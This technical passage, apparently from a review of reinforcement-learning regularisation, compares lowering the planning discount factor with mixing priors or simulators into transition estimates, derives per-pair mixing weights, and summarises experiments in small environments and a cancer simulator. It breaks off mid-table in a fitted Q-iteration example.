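In the safe-or-risky example, common mixing applies to both actions, whereas the earlier prior applied only to "risky". With ε = 0.5, the agent plans as if each action had a 50% chance of leading to an outcome state drawn from v instead of where it normally leads. (The theorem assumes that γ is below 1, but the argument works here without discounting because there is only one decision.) Let C be the average worth of a state drawn from v, and p̂ the estimated chance that "risky" succeeds. Then "safe" is worth 4 + C/2, and "risky"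 is worth 5p̂ + C/2. C cancels, so the agent chooses "risky" only if p̂ is above 0.8, compared with 0.4 without mixing.

Clearing the new threshold after two tries takes two successes, so the error rate falls from 51% to 9%. Under common mixing, the choice of v makes no difference, because any optimism in v benefits "safe" as much as "risky". When the prior applied to "risky" alone, a uniform prior left the error rate at 51%, and a prior of 0.9 raised it to 100%.

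The improvement depends on "safe" really being the better action. If the true chance of success is 0.7, "risky" is worth 7 and the agent should take it.

| True chance of success | Better action | Right choice without mixing | Right choice with mixing | Average loss without mixing | Average loss with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | safe | 49% | 91% | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | risky | 91% | 49% | 0.27 | 1.53 |

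Mixing improves the average result by 0.42 in one case and worsens it by 1.26 in the other. A designer who considers only these two cases possible should therefore mix at this weight only if the first is more than three times as likely as the second.

More data makes the second case worse if ε stays at 0.5. After 20 tries, "risky" needs at least 17 successes to be chosen, and with a true chance of 0.7 this happens in only 11% of datasets. The agent is fairly sure that the chance is about 0.7, but the threshold is still 0.8. If the prior were worth a fixed two observations, ε would fall to 1/11 after 20 tries. Applying that weight to both actions lowers the threshold to 0.44, and the agent chooses correctly in over 99% of datasets. But if the true chance is 0.3, the weaker mixing leads the agent to wrongly take the risk in 11% of datasets, compared with almost none at ε = 0.5.

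A small change to the example shows that common mixing penalises delay rather than risk. Suppose "safe" also gives its reward of 4 one step later, by leading with certainty to a state worth 4. Mixing now halves the value of both rewards, the threshold returns to 0.4, and the error rate after two tries is 51% again. The agent is as uncertain about "risky" as before, but "safe" no longer gives its reward sooner.

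### What breaks the equivalence

The proof works only if the added term is the same for every state-action pair. If each pair has its own weight ε(s, a), the term becomes γ ε(s, a) C, where C is again the average value of a state drawn from v. The term then no longer cancels, and the choice of v matters. A high C makes the actions with the largest weights more attractive, and a low C makes them less attractive. Any Dirichlet prior of fixed magnitude has this effect when some pairs have more data than others.

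Rathnam and colleagues note that giving each pair its own discount factor does not restore the equivalence. Lowering a pair's discount factor pulls its future value toward zero, whereas strengthening its prior pulls that value toward C. With rewards between 0 and 1, lowering the discount factor can only make a rarely tried action look worse, while strengthening the prior can also make it look better.

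Even with equal weights, lowering the discount factor is not equivalent to mixing in a prior that differs between state-action pairs. For example, a designer may know that one action usually moves a swimmer upstream and another downstream. Mixing in the matching prediction for each action gives the planner this information, which a discount factor can't express.

A prior can be the same for all actions in a state and still not act like a lower discount factor. One method that Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez compared is to plan as if some fraction of actions will be random. When rewards depend only on the state, this amounts to mixing each action's transitions with the average over all actions in the same state. The added term is equal for all actions in a state, so it doesn't directly change their ranking. But it differs between states, so it changes the value of reaching each state and therefore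 affects earlier decisions.

The theorem also implies that a simulator whose next states don't depend on the current state or action has no advantage over a lower discount factor when mixed in at a constant rate. It has the same effect on average, but adds sampling noise. One example is a simulator that draws next states at random from all the states the agent has visited.

### A reference policy under average reward

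For a system that runs indefinitely, such as a queue, the designer may care about the average reward per step and have no natural discount factor. Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, describe an older result by Ross that converts some of these problems into discounted ones. It requires a state that the process enters next with probability at least α, whatever the current state and action. The conversion uses the equivalence theorem's argument in reverse. The true transitions already contain a common part of weight α, and removing it and rescaling the rest gives a problem with discount factor 1 − α. Later researchers extended the result from a single state to a common distribution.

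*Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) builds on this connection. Its title uses "mixing" in a different sense. A process mixes if its state depends less and less on where it started. The method pulls the learned policy toward a reference policy that is known to mix, and leaves the transition model unchanged. Under the reference policy, the distribution of states after m steps contains a part of weight β that is the same for every starting state and first action.

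If the pull toward the reference policy is strong enough, the learned policy gives every action at least a fraction g of its probability under the reference policy. Over m steps, the learned policy then keeps at least β × g^(m−1) of the common part. This retained weight plays the role of one minus a discount factor. Every m rounds of exact updates multiply the value error by at most one minus the retained weight, and m divided by the retained weight replaces the effective horizon. A stronger pull raises g and guarantees faster convergence, but moves the solution further from the true optimum. The method targets slow convergence and poor exploration, so it does not directly protect against a wrong transition model.

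Its benefit depends on how well the reference policy suits the environment. Roger and colleagues tested it on two rooms joined by a short corridor, comparing a reference policy that favours the doorway with a uniformly random one. When attempts to enter the corridor succeeded only 5% of the time, favouring the doorway cut the number of exact updates needed for a given improvement by a factor of 2.4. For an agent learning from a single run of experience, it also shortened the rounds of data collection by up to a factor of 5. When every attempt succeeded, favouring the doorway had little effect on the number of exact updates and made the rounds of data collection three times as long.

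## Theory: how much to mix in for each state and action

Lowering the discount factor gives the implied prior the same weight for a state-action pair seen twice as for one seen 20 times. Rathnam and colleagues instead calculate a separate weight for each pair, chosen to make that pair's transition estimate as accurate as possible on average.

### The weight with the smallest error

For a state-action pair that the agent has tried n times, let T_k be the true probability of next state k, T̂_k its observed frequency and p_k the prior's prediction. The mixed estimate is (1 − ε)T̂_k + εp_k. Its error is the squared difference from T_k, summed over all next states and averaged over the datasets that n tries could produce.

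Two things contribute to this error. An observed frequency has variance T_k(1 − T_k)/n, and mixing multiplies that by (1 − ε)². Observed frequencies are right on average, so the only systematic error comes from the prior, and it is ε(p_k − T_k). Write σ² for the sum of T_k(1 − T_k) over all next states, and d² for the sum of (p_k − T_k)². The expected squared error is then

(1 − ε)² σ²/n + ε² d².

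The derivative with respect to ε is zero where (1 − ε)σ²/n = εd², which gives

ε* = K / (K + n), where K = σ²/d².

(This K is unrelated to the number of candidate policies in the bound on planning loss.) The formula matches the mixing weight of a Dirichlet prior, so K is the ideal prior magnitude for this state-action pair. K doesn't grow with the amount of data, and it is large if the outcomes are noisy and the prior is close to the truth.

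Suppose an action can lead to four states with true probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the prior is uniform. Then σ² is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48, and d² is 0.45² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.27. K is about 1.78, so the best weight on the prior is 0.47 after two tries and 0.08 after 20.

Substituting ε* back into the error gives (1 − ε*)σ²/n. The ideal weight is therefore also the share of the expected error that mixing removes, 47% after two tries but only 8% after 20. The error is a quadratic function of ε, symmetric around ε*, so any weight between 0 and 2ε* is better than no mixing. That upper limit is 0.94 after two tries but only 0.16 after 20, so a designer who has to guess the weight can safely guess high only where data are scarce.

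### A simulator in place of the uniform prior

Rathnam and colleagues derive the weight for a uniform prior. Their derivation requires the probabilities p_k to be fixed in advance but not equal, so a simulator's predictions can directly replace the uniform probabilities. Fienberg and Holland had already published the general formula for tables of counts in the early 1970s, according to Agresti and Hitchcock (2005) in *Bayesian inference for categorical data analysis*.

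If the simulator predicts probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the same action, two of them are wrong by 0.1 each, so d² is only 0.02 and K rises to 24.

| Mixed in | K | ε* after 2 tries | ε* after 20 tries | Error after 2 tries | Error after 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Uniform prior | 1.78 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.022 |
| Simulator | 24 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

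This slightly wrong simulator counts as much as 24 real observations of the pair, so it still gets more than half the weight after 20 tries. This value of K applies only to this pair, and K could be close to zero for another action if the simulator is badly wrong about it.

The calculation assumes that the agent has direct access to the simulator's probabilities. If it has only a handful of simulated transitions, their sampling noise reduces the weight the simulator should get. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (Hausser and Strimmer, 2008) gives a more general formula that covers this case. With ten simulated transitions for the pair, the best weight on the simulator after two real tries falls from 0.92 to 0.75. The formula also allows for a simulator fitted to the same observations as T̂. The two estimates then share some of their errors, so averaging them removes less error.

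### Estimating the weight without knowing the truth

K depends on the true probabilities, and an agent that knew those would have no use for a prior. The obvious substitute is to put the observed frequencies in their place:

K̂ = (1 − Σ T̂_k²) / Σ (p_k − T̂_k)².

Fienberg and Holland proposed this estimate, and D'Orazio's *Pseudo-Bayes estimates of cell probabilities* documents a software routine that uses it. The denominator is the squared gap between the prior and the data, so the prior gets more weight when the two are close.

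The substitution fails when there is the least data. After one observation, T̂ gives probability 1 to the state that occurred. The numerator is 1 − 1 = 0, so K̂ and ε are both zero and the agent ignores the prior. In the example with four next states and a uniform prior, the ideal weight at that point is 0.64. A weight of zero is correct if the transition is deterministic, because one observation then reveals everything, but a single observation can't show whether the transition is deterministic or noisy.

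A second observation only partly fixes this. The two tries end in the same state 52% of the time, and then ε is again zero. Otherwise ε is 0.5, close to the ideal 0.47.

The estimate has another flaw, which mainly affects good priors. The prior-data gap contains sampling noise as well as the prior's error, so its square averages d² + σ²/n. This makes an accurate simulator look worse than it is. The simulator in the example should get a weight of 0.92 after two tries, but the plug-in weight averages 0.26.

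Agresti and Chuang (1989), in *Model-based Bayesian methods for estimating cell proportions in cross-classification tables*, describe a correction. It forms an unbiased estimate of the total error and picks the weight that minimises that. The result is the weight that Hausser and Strimmer use:

ε = (1 − Σ T̂_k²) / [(n − 1) Σ (p_k − T̂_k)²], with a ceiling of 1.

This formula gives the prior more weight, but it is undefined (0/0) after one observation. After two, with a uniform prior over four states, the weight is 0 if the outcomes agree and 1 if they differ. The formula works better with larger samples. Hausser and Strimmer simulated 1,000 categories with 10 to 10,000 observations, and it estimated the probabilities accurately under all four kinds of true distribution they tried. Adding a fixed half or whole imaginary observation to every category worked very well when the probabilities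 were evenly spread, but failed completely when a few categories held nearly all the probability. Many environments resemble the second case, because an action usually leads to only a few of the possible states.

### Averaging over plausible truths

Rathnam and colleagues wanted a method for pairs with very few observations. Their remedy, which Rathnam and colleagues spelled out in the 2023 paper, is to consider many possible truths instead of one:

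1. Combine a Dirichlet prior with the pair's observed counts to get a posterior distribution over its transition probabilities.
2. Draw many candidate sets of probabilities from that posterior.
3. For each candidate, calculate the expected squared error at a range of values of ε, as if that candidate were the truth.
4. Use the ε with the lowest average error across the candidates.

After one observation, most candidates are noisy, so the weight no longer falls to zero. It is 0.8 if we start with one imaginary observation of each of the four next states.

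But that number depends on the starting prior. If the starting prior were worth one observation in total, the weight would be 0.5. When the starting prior and the mixed-in prior are both uniform, the K that this method gives after one observation equals the magnitude of the starting prior. The designer therefore still has to decide how much a prior is worth, but does so when choosing the starting prior. The data start to matter as observations accumulate.

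A simpler rule sets K to √n, which requires no estimation. Hausser and Strimmer list this as the minimax prior, which has the smallest worst-case error. With a uniform prior over S states, the expected error is (1 − 1/S)/(1 + √n)², whatever the true probabilities are. The next table compares the rules after two tries, with a uniform prior over four states. One column uses the earlier noisy action, and the other uses an action that always leads to the same state.

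| Rule | Weight after two tries | Error, noisy action | Error, deterministic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Plug-in estimate | 0 or 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Hausser and Strimmer's weight | 0 or 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Averaging over the posterior (starting prior worth 4) | 0.62 or 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| K = √n | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Best weight, truth known | 0.47 (noisy) or 0 (deterministic) | 0.13 | 0 |

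For the noisy action, averaging over the posterior achieves most of the available improvement, while the plug-in estimate achieves about a third. But averaging does the most harm if the action is deterministic. The √n rule looks good here partly because, after two tries, its K of √2 is close to the ideal 1.78. After 20 tries it is slightly worse than no mixing, and Hausser and Strimmer found it only a little better than raw frequencies. It also ignores the prior's quality, so it would give a good simulator too little weight.

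*Estimation of Multinomial Probabilities* (Alam, 1979) proved that raw frequencies are admissible under squared error, so even a rule that beat them in both columns would have a higher expected error for some other true probabilities. By contrast, when estimating the means of three or more normally distributed quantities, James and Stein's shrinkage rule has a lower expected error than the raw observations whatever the true means are. *Power Transformations of Relative Count Data as a Shrinkage Problem* (2022) notes that frequencies of this kind have no such "Stein effect". A pair-specific weight therefore relies on transitions being noisy and the prior being roughly right. It helped in most of the small environments where Rathnam and colleagues tried it.

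### Continuous states

An agent whose state is a position or a temperature may never visit exactly the same state twice, so it has no counts to put in the formula. Rathnam and colleagues handle a single continuous state variable with kernel regression. To predict the next state from state s under some action, the method averages the next states observed after that action, giving the most weight to observations that started near s. The mixed prediction is (1 − ε) times this average plus ε times the mean of the prior. The weight is

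ε* = (standard error)² / [(standard error)² + (prior-data gap)²].

This is the same formula as before, since K/(K + n) equals (σ²/n)/(σ²/n + d²). The squared standard error replaces the sampling variance σ²/n, and the squared gap between the prior's mean and the regression's prediction replaces d².

Suppose the state is a position between 0 and 1 and the prior is uniform, with mean 0.5. If the regression predicts 0.7 with a standard error of 0.1, the gap between the prediction and the prior mean is 0.2, and the weight on the prior is 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2. With a quarter of the data and the same prediction, the standard error would be about 0.2 and the weight would rise to about 0.5. The prior gets more than half the weight whenever the gap is smaller than one standard error.

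The continuous version estimates the noise level from all the data for an action, by comparing the next states of observations that start from neighbouring states, so a single nearby observation no longer looks noiseless. It still counts sampling noise as error in the prior. If the prior's mean is exactly right and the regression errors follow a normal distribution, the ideal weight is 1, but the formula gives 0.66 on average.

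Two other weaknesses come from the regression. First, its standard error can't exceed the estimated noise level, however far away the nearest observation is. With the usual bell-shaped weighting, the formula can therefore still rely on the data even in regions the agent has never visited. Second, Rathnam and colleagues assume the regression is unbiased, which is least plausible where observations are far apart.

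The formula compares only means. If an action sends the agent to position 0 half the time and to position 1 otherwise, the mean is 0.5, the same as for a uniform prior. The gap is then zero and the prior gets all the weight, although the two distributions are very different. The advantage of using means is that the planner needs only one predicted next state per state-action pair and can calculate all the weights before planning starts. Neural-network learners usually have neither counts nor a standard error of this kind, and some use ensemble disagreement instead.

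### A more accurate model can leave the policy unchanged

All these weights minimise the error in the transition estimate, but a more accurate estimate can lead to a worse choice of action. In the safe-or-risky example, "risky" is the better choice if its chance of success is above 0.4. If the true chance is 0.3, an estimate of 0.41 is off by only 0.11 but makes the agent wrongly choose "risky", whereas an estimate of 0 is off by 0.3 and still leads to the right choice.

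The ideal weight can also reduce estimation error without improving decisions. With a uniform prior and two tries, K for "risky" is 0.42/0.08 = 5.25, and ε* is 0.72. Mixing at this weight removes 72% of the expected squared error in the transition estimate but changes no decisions, so the error rate stays at 51%.

Rathnam and colleagues make the same point with River Swim, a standard test problem with six states in a row. The agent can drift left to a small reward or swim right against the current toward a large one, and the best policy is to swim right. A model that greatly overestimates the chance of moving right still produces that policy, but a smaller underestimate can make the agent stop swimming right. Squared error ignores the direction of a mistake and the value of the states it involves. Rathnam and colleagues accept this limitation and call an accurate transition matrix a reasonable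 step toward a good policy. They also point to research that trains models to predict values correctly instead of transitions.

A simulator can make the agent's decisions better or worse. Suppose it gives "risky" a 0.2 chance of success, and the designer sets ε to 0.8. After two tries, the mixed estimate is 0.16, 0.26 or 0.36 for zero, one or two successes. All three are below 0.4, so the agent always chooses "safe". The table shows how often it chooses wrongly if the true chance is 0.3, which makes "safe" better, and if it is 0.7, which makes "risky" better.

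| Weight on the simulator | Wrong choices, true chance 0.3 | Wrong choices, true chance 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 0% | 100% |
| Plug-in estimate | 9% | 51% |
| Best weight, truth known (0.91 or 0.30) | 0% | 9% |

At ε = 0.8, the simulator removes every error if the true chance is 0.3 and makes every choice wrong if it is 0.7. Compared with no mixing, the agent gains 0.51 on average in the first case and loses 2.73 in the second.

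The best weights in the last row would be safe in both cases, but choosing them requires knowing which case is true. The plug-in weight depends only on the data, and two tries provide little information. One success and one failure occur 42% of the time in either case, so that result gives no reason to prefer one case to the other. The choice then depends entirely on how much the designer trusts the simulator.

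As with common mixing, a fixed weight cancels the benefit of more data. At ε = 0.8, the estimate cannot exceed 0.36, even if "risky" has succeeded every time. With the plug-in weight, the agent chooses wrongly after 20 tries in 11% of datasets if the true chance of success is 0.3, and in about 0.5% if it is 0.7. These error rates are the same as without mixing.

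## Experiments in small environments whose true transitions are known

A more accurate transition estimate can still lead to a worse choice of action, so proofs about estimation error don't show whether a prior or a lower discount factor helps an agent. Several groups have tested these methods in small artificial environments, where they know the true transition probabilities and can calculate each policy's value exactly.

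### The common design

The experiments follow a procedure that Jiang and colleagues used in 2015:

1. Take an environment with known transition probabilities, or generate one at random.
2. Draw a small dataset of transitions from it.
3. Estimate the transition model by counting.
4. Regularise the model at a range of strengths, by lowering γp or by mixing in a prior.
5. Compute the best policy for each regularised model.
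6. Calculate that policy's value in the true environment, at the true discount factor, and subtract it from the best achievable value.
7. Repeat with many datasets and average the losses.

These losses are averages over all states, whereas the theorems limit the loss in the worst state.

Each regularisation method is tested on the same datasets with everything else fixed, so a reliable difference in loss must come from the regularisation. Researchers can also calculate how well an agent would do with the ideal mixing weight, which no real agent could know.

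These experiments are limited to environments small enough to solve exactly. A table of counts can also represent any transition probabilities, so the model's only errors come from having too few observations, whereas a neural network may stay wrong however much data it gets.

### Intermediate planning discounts do best

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions. Each state-action pair could lead to five of the ten states, with random probabilities, and had an average reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The true discount factor was 0.99. For each environment they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten randomly chosen actions.

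The smallest datasets therefore had 50 transitions to cover 20 pairs. If every transition came from a random pair, one or two pairs would typically have no data. The agent also had to estimate the rewards, which it observed with a little noise.

Jiang and colleagues tried 11 planning discount factors (γp) from 0 to 0.99. Planning loss was U-shaped and lowest at an intermediate γp. More data lowered the curve and moved its lowest point to a higher γp. In the environment they plotted as typical, average losses lay between 0 and about 5.

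A companion test with known rewards compared each policy's value in the estimated model with its value in the true environment, using 2, 5, 10 or 20 samples per state-action pair. As the discount factor γp rose, the value in the estimated model kept rising, but the true value rose and then fell, which shows the overfitting directly. Choosing γp by the value in the estimated model would therefore always have led to the highest discount factor.

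The values in that test were between 70 and 82, so a loss of 5 is only about 6% or 7% of the total.

The best γp for each dataset also rose with the amount of data, with averages between about 0.4 and 0.65. This trend is more informative than the exact averages, because ties probably pulled them toward 0.5. Neighbouring discount factors often produce the same policy in such small environments. When several gave the same loss, Jiang and colleagues picked one at random, and a random pick from their 11 values averages 0.5.

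The trend held within nearly every environment, but the correlations between dataset size and the best γp were modest, at most about 0.6. The best discount factor can differ a lot between datasets of the same size, so a rule based on size alone would often miss it.

In 2018, Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the U-shaped curves without noise in the rewards. A similar pattern appears with neural networks. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks.

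### Choosing the discount factor from the data

The best γp in all these curves was found using the true environment. A real agent would have to choose it from the data, so Jiang and colleagues tested cross-validation. They split the transitions at random into three parts, fitted a model to two of them, and used it to compute a policy at each candidate γp. They then evaluated these policies at the true discount factor in a second model, fitted to the remaining part. They repeated this until each part had been used once for evaluation, then chose the γp whose policies had the highest average value.

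Over 10,000 random environments, no fixed discount factor γp did best at every dataset size. A value of 0.3 lost too much when data were plentiful, as did 0.99 when data were scarce. Choosing γp by cross-validation came close to the best fixed value at every size.

This works surprisingly well. With five trajectories, the evaluation part would contain only about 17 transitions. If these came from random state-action pairs, about eight of the 20 pairs would have no data, and the evaluation model would use default values for them. Jiang and colleagues also warn of a bias: a policy's value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so errors in the evaluation model don't average out even though its individual probabilities are right on average. A small sample also makes the environment look less random than it is, which can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

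Rathnam and colleagues argue that cross-validation suits this problem poorly because regularisation matters most when there is too little data to split. Their formula for the weight of each state-action pair doesn't require splitting the data, but it does require a starting prior. They compared it with a range of fixed regularisation strengths but not with cross-validation, so the experiments don't show which of the two methods a designer should use.

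### Limiting the planner in other ways

If overfitting comes from searching too many policies, other restrictions on the search should also help. Arumugam and colleagues tested one such restriction in the same kind of random environment. They kept the true discount factor but made the agent plan as if a fixed share of its actions would be random.

An intermediate share of random actions worked best, and the best share fell as the data grew. The plotted results were almost a mirror image of those for the discount factor. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that random actions may shorten the effective horizon, because a series of them makes later states harder to predict and so less important to the plan.

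Their own bound supports this idea. If a share x of the actions is random and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then in an accurate model the restriction costs at most

x / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − x))].

The corresponding limit for a planning discount factor of γ(1 − x) is the same expression multiplied by γ. At γ = 0.99 the two limits differ by 1%, so planning with 40% random actions has nearly the same worst-case loss as lowering the discount factor by 40%. This makes the mirror image less surprising, though it doesn't prove that the two methods choose the same policies.

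Another restriction is to use a smaller policy. Arumugam and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently on a target. They collected 40,000 episodes of 200 steps, trained a small neural network to predict the next state, and then trained policies inside that learned model. Each policy was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1 to 2,000 units.

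Larger policies kept performing better in the learned model, but performance in the real task began to fall once policies had more than about 250 units. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the cause, since the dataset had 8 million transitions. The model had only two layers of 32 units and was trained on data from a different policy, so it was probably inaccurate in situations that the new policies tended to reach. Planner overfitting can therefore occur even with abundant data.

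Jiang and colleagues found a related effect with an accurate simulator. They used UCT, a search method that samples possible futures from the current state, on a task in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. The errors came from sampling too few futures. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sampled futures, the rover earned the most when it searched to an intermediate depth, and the best depth rose with the number of samples. Episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps, but searching that far would have taken too long, so the plotted depths went up to only 20 steps.

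Restricting the policies helps only if it removes the ones that the model ranks wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* illustrates this with a three-state environment in which a policy is defined by its probability of choosing the first action, which is the same in every state. In the true environment, a higher probability is always better. One faulty model reverses this ranking only for probabilities below about 0.3, so excluding those policies would remove the problem. Another faulty model reverses the ranking everywhere, so no restriction would help unless it left only one policy.

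### A lower discount factor against a uniform prior

In 2023, Rathnam and colleagues used the same design to test their claim that lowering the discount factor does harm when some state-action pairs have more data than others, because the prior it implies has the same weight for every pair.

In the first experiment, every state-action pair had the same number of observations, in random environments like those of Jiang and colleagues. A lower discount factor and a uniform prior produced identical losses at every regularization strength, as the equivalence theorem implies. The losses ranged from about 2.24 to 2.40.

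In the main comparison, the state and action for each observation were drawn at random. Some state-action pairs therefore had more data than others, but the datasets were not heavily skewed. The reward function was known. The 2024 version of the study used 5,000 datasets and compared three methods: a lower discount factor, a uniform prior with the same magnitude for all pairs, and a uniform prior with a separate magnitude for each pair. The separate magnitudes were computed by averaging over plausible transition probabilities.

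The test environments were quite different from each other:

- The random chain is the 10-state environment of Jiang and colleagues.
- River Swim has six states, with the large reward upstream on the right. Swimming left always succeeds, while swimming right often fails.
- Loop, which appears only in the 2023 paper, has nine states forming two loops that share one state. Half of the time, the environment replaces the agent's action with a random one.
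- GridWorld, which replaced Loop in 2024, is a four-by-four grid. Each state has its own random probability that a move works as intended. Otherwise, the agent jumps to another state, fixed in advance for each starting state.

The next table gives the approximate range of losses in the published plots, across all methods and strengths.

| Environment | Range of losses | Lower discount factor or uniform prior of equal magnitude? |
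|---|---|---|
| Random chain | 2.4–2.85 | Uniform prior clearly better |
| River Swim | 6–30 | Uniform prior clearly better |
| Loop | 5.7–6.0 | Uniform prior better |
| GridWorld | 36.6–38.4 | About equal |
| Cancer simulator | 240–300 | About equal |

A clear advantage can still be small. In the random chain, the best and worst results differ by about half a unit, which is less than 1% of the total value, since policies there are worth 70 or more. In River Swim, the largest loss is five times the smallest, probably because an agent that doesn't plan far enough ahead to reach the large reward can stay at the small one indefinitely.

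Uneven data are the only change from the test in which the two methods tied, so they must cause the gap in the random chain. With uneven data, a lower discount factor gives the wrong weight to pairs with a few observations and provides no estimate for pairs with none. The published losses don't separate these two effects.

### Why the methods tied in GridWorld

In GridWorld, the loss was only about 5% higher in the worst setting than in the best, so most of the loss remained with every method.

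One likely reason is that a uniform prior fits GridWorld badly, because each action leads to at most two of the 16 states. The formula for the ideal prior magnitude gives a uniform prior there a weight of at most 1.14 observations, and less if one outcome is much more likely than the other. In the random chain, where each action can lead to half of the states, the weight is typically four or five observations. With so little weight in GridWorld, the prior can't improve the estimate much, however a designer distributes that weight among the pairs.

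This explanation is incomplete because the formula doesn't account for accuracy mattering more for some actions than others. In River Swim, swimming left always has the same result, so the ideal weight on a uniform prior is zero for that action. Yet the uniform prior did much better there than a lower discount factor.

### A larger test with a cancer simulator

The most realistic test used a simulator of low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour, under treatment with the chemotherapy drug TMZ. Other researchers had fitted the simulator's parameters for this drug to data from 24 patients and kept 96 more for validation. The state consists of three tumour measurements and the drug concentration. Rathnam and colleagues divided each into quartiles, which gives 256 states. Each month the agent decides whether to give the drug. Its reward is the reduction in tumour size, minus a penalty for treatment.

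They varied the randomness of the transitions, the treatment penalty, the noise in the starting state and how often patients in the dataset received the drug. This last setting matters most for their argument because when patients rarely receive the drug, there is much less data about treatment than about waiting. Yet a lower discount factor and a uniform prior of equal magnitude performed similarly throughout. The weakness that theory predicts, and that appeared in the random chain, made little difference here.

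The test also relaxes one simplification of the smaller tests. Dividing measurements into quartiles puts different patients in the same state, so some of the model's error would remain even with unlimited data. But the simulator still serves as the true environment, so the losses measure only how well each policy treats simulated patients.

### Separate weights for each pair

In all these environments, Rathnam and colleagues found that separate weights either did better than a lower discount factor or came close to the best result achievable with any single strength. The separate weights performed about as well as a uniform prior of equal magnitude, or better.

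The main advantage of the separate weights is that the designer doesn't have to choose a strength. In the cancer simulator, the worst fixed strengths lost about 300, compared with 240 for the best, and a designer who doesn't know the true transitions might pick either. The separate weights came close to 240 without any tuning.

The plots for the random chain and the other small environments in the 2024 study also show the loss with ideal weights, which are calculated from the true transition probabilities. As expected, the agent did worse with estimated weights than with ideal ones. Much of the difficulty is therefore in estimating the right weight from a few observations.

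### Priors that suit the environment

A uniform prior uses none of what a designer may know about an environment. For River Swim, Rathnam and colleagues tested a more informed prior in which swimming left always moves the agent left and swimming right always moves it right. This hand-chosen prior gave lower losses than either the uniform prior or a lower discount factor.

The prior is correct about swimming left but overestimates how often swimming right succeeds. This error favours the correct decision, so an agent could ignore the data, plan from the prior alone and still have zero loss. The experiment shows that a good prior helps, but it is a weak test of how to combine a prior with data. A prior that exaggerated the current would have been a harder test.

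Another experiment from the 2023 study by Rathnam and colleagues systematically varied how well the prior matched the environment. The environment had ten states in a loop, with high rewards in three neighbouring states. The two actions were "probably stay" and "probably leave". Leaving could lead to the next state or to a random one, and the two actions could be quite different or nearly the same. The experiment compared a uniform prior with planning as if some actions would be random, which in effect mixes each action's transitions with the average over all actions.

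Losses ranged from about 6 to 14. The method whose added transitions were closer to the true ones did better. A uniform prior suits an environment where leaving leads to a random state, while planning with random actions suits one where the two actions have similar effects. It is therefore hard to name a best regulariser without describing the environment.

The kernel-regression method, which sets the weight on a uniform prior separately for each position and action, was tested on a continuous version of River Swim. The agent's position is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is 0.25 at the lower end, 0.375 at the upper end and zero in the middle.

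Losses ranged from about 3.2 to 4.4. The variable mixing strength did better than every fixed strength, including zero. In this version, a fixed strength gives the same policies as a lower discount factor, so the variable strength also did better than lowering the discount factor.

However, the environment favours the method. Attempts to swim upstream send the agent to a uniformly random position half the time, and attempts to swim downstream do so a quarter of the time. Before noise is added, an upstream attempt from position 0.2 leads on average to 0.43, and a downstream attempt from 0.8 leads to 0.575. The uniform prior predicts an average of 0.5 in both cases, so its average is always fairly close. Rathnam and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on choosing a prior that matches the environment.

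### Better predictions, same decisions

With a tabular model, more data eventually make the transition estimate exact, and the policy computed from it becomes optimal. In recent experiments with neural networks, the model's accuracy was less closely tied to the policy's performance.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three trained versions of a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change, on a navigation task with two rooms. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst at long-range planning. The paper suggests that an accurate model may make the planner choose more extreme actions, but does not test this. The versions also differed in how many past observations they used, and each result comes from only 50 episodes, so accuracy may not be the cause of the poor planning.

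*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) varied only the amount of training data for one type of model. Going from 25 to 400 episodes cut the prediction error by a factor of 3.4, but formal tests found that the agent's reward was equivalent for all ten pairs of dataset sizes. The paper also compared types of model that differed in accuracy, while varying how far ahead the planner looked and how many plans it sampled. The models earned equivalent rewards in 11 of the 12 combinations of planner settings. In the other, the planner looked 20 steps ahead but sampled only 20 plans, and every model performed poorly.

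## Theory and experiments for model-free learning

A model-free learner such as Q-learning stores no transition probabilities, so a designer can't mix a prior into them. The designer can instead mix the value of the next state with a constant. If r is the reward and V(s′) is the highest Q in the next state s′, the usual Q-learning target of r + γV(s′) becomes the mixed target

r + γ[(1 − ε)V(s′) + εC],

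where C is the same number for every state-action pair, such as the average of V over all states.

Rathnam and colleagues proved that, for any C, exact planning with this target gives the same policy as planning without mixing at a discount factor of (1 − ε)γ. As in the model-based theorem, this is because mixing adds a constant, γεC, to every reward. When C is the average over all states, the mixing corresponds to a uniform prior in a transition model. In model-free learning, it pulls the values of all state-action pairs closer together.

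### One round of fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration is a model-free method for fixed datasets. In each round, it computes a target for every observed transition and then refits Q to the targets. When Q is stored as a table, the new Q(s, a) is the average of the targets for that pair.

Suppose there are three states, currently worth 10, 4 and 1, so their average C is 5. The discount factor is 0.9, ε is 0.5 and every reward is 1. The dataset has two transitions for pair A, which end in the states worth 10 and 4, and one for pair B, which ends in the state worth 1. For A's transition to the state worth 10, the mixed target is 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5) = 7.75.

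| Update | Targets for A | New value of A | New value of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9, no mixing | 10 and 4.6 | 7.3 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
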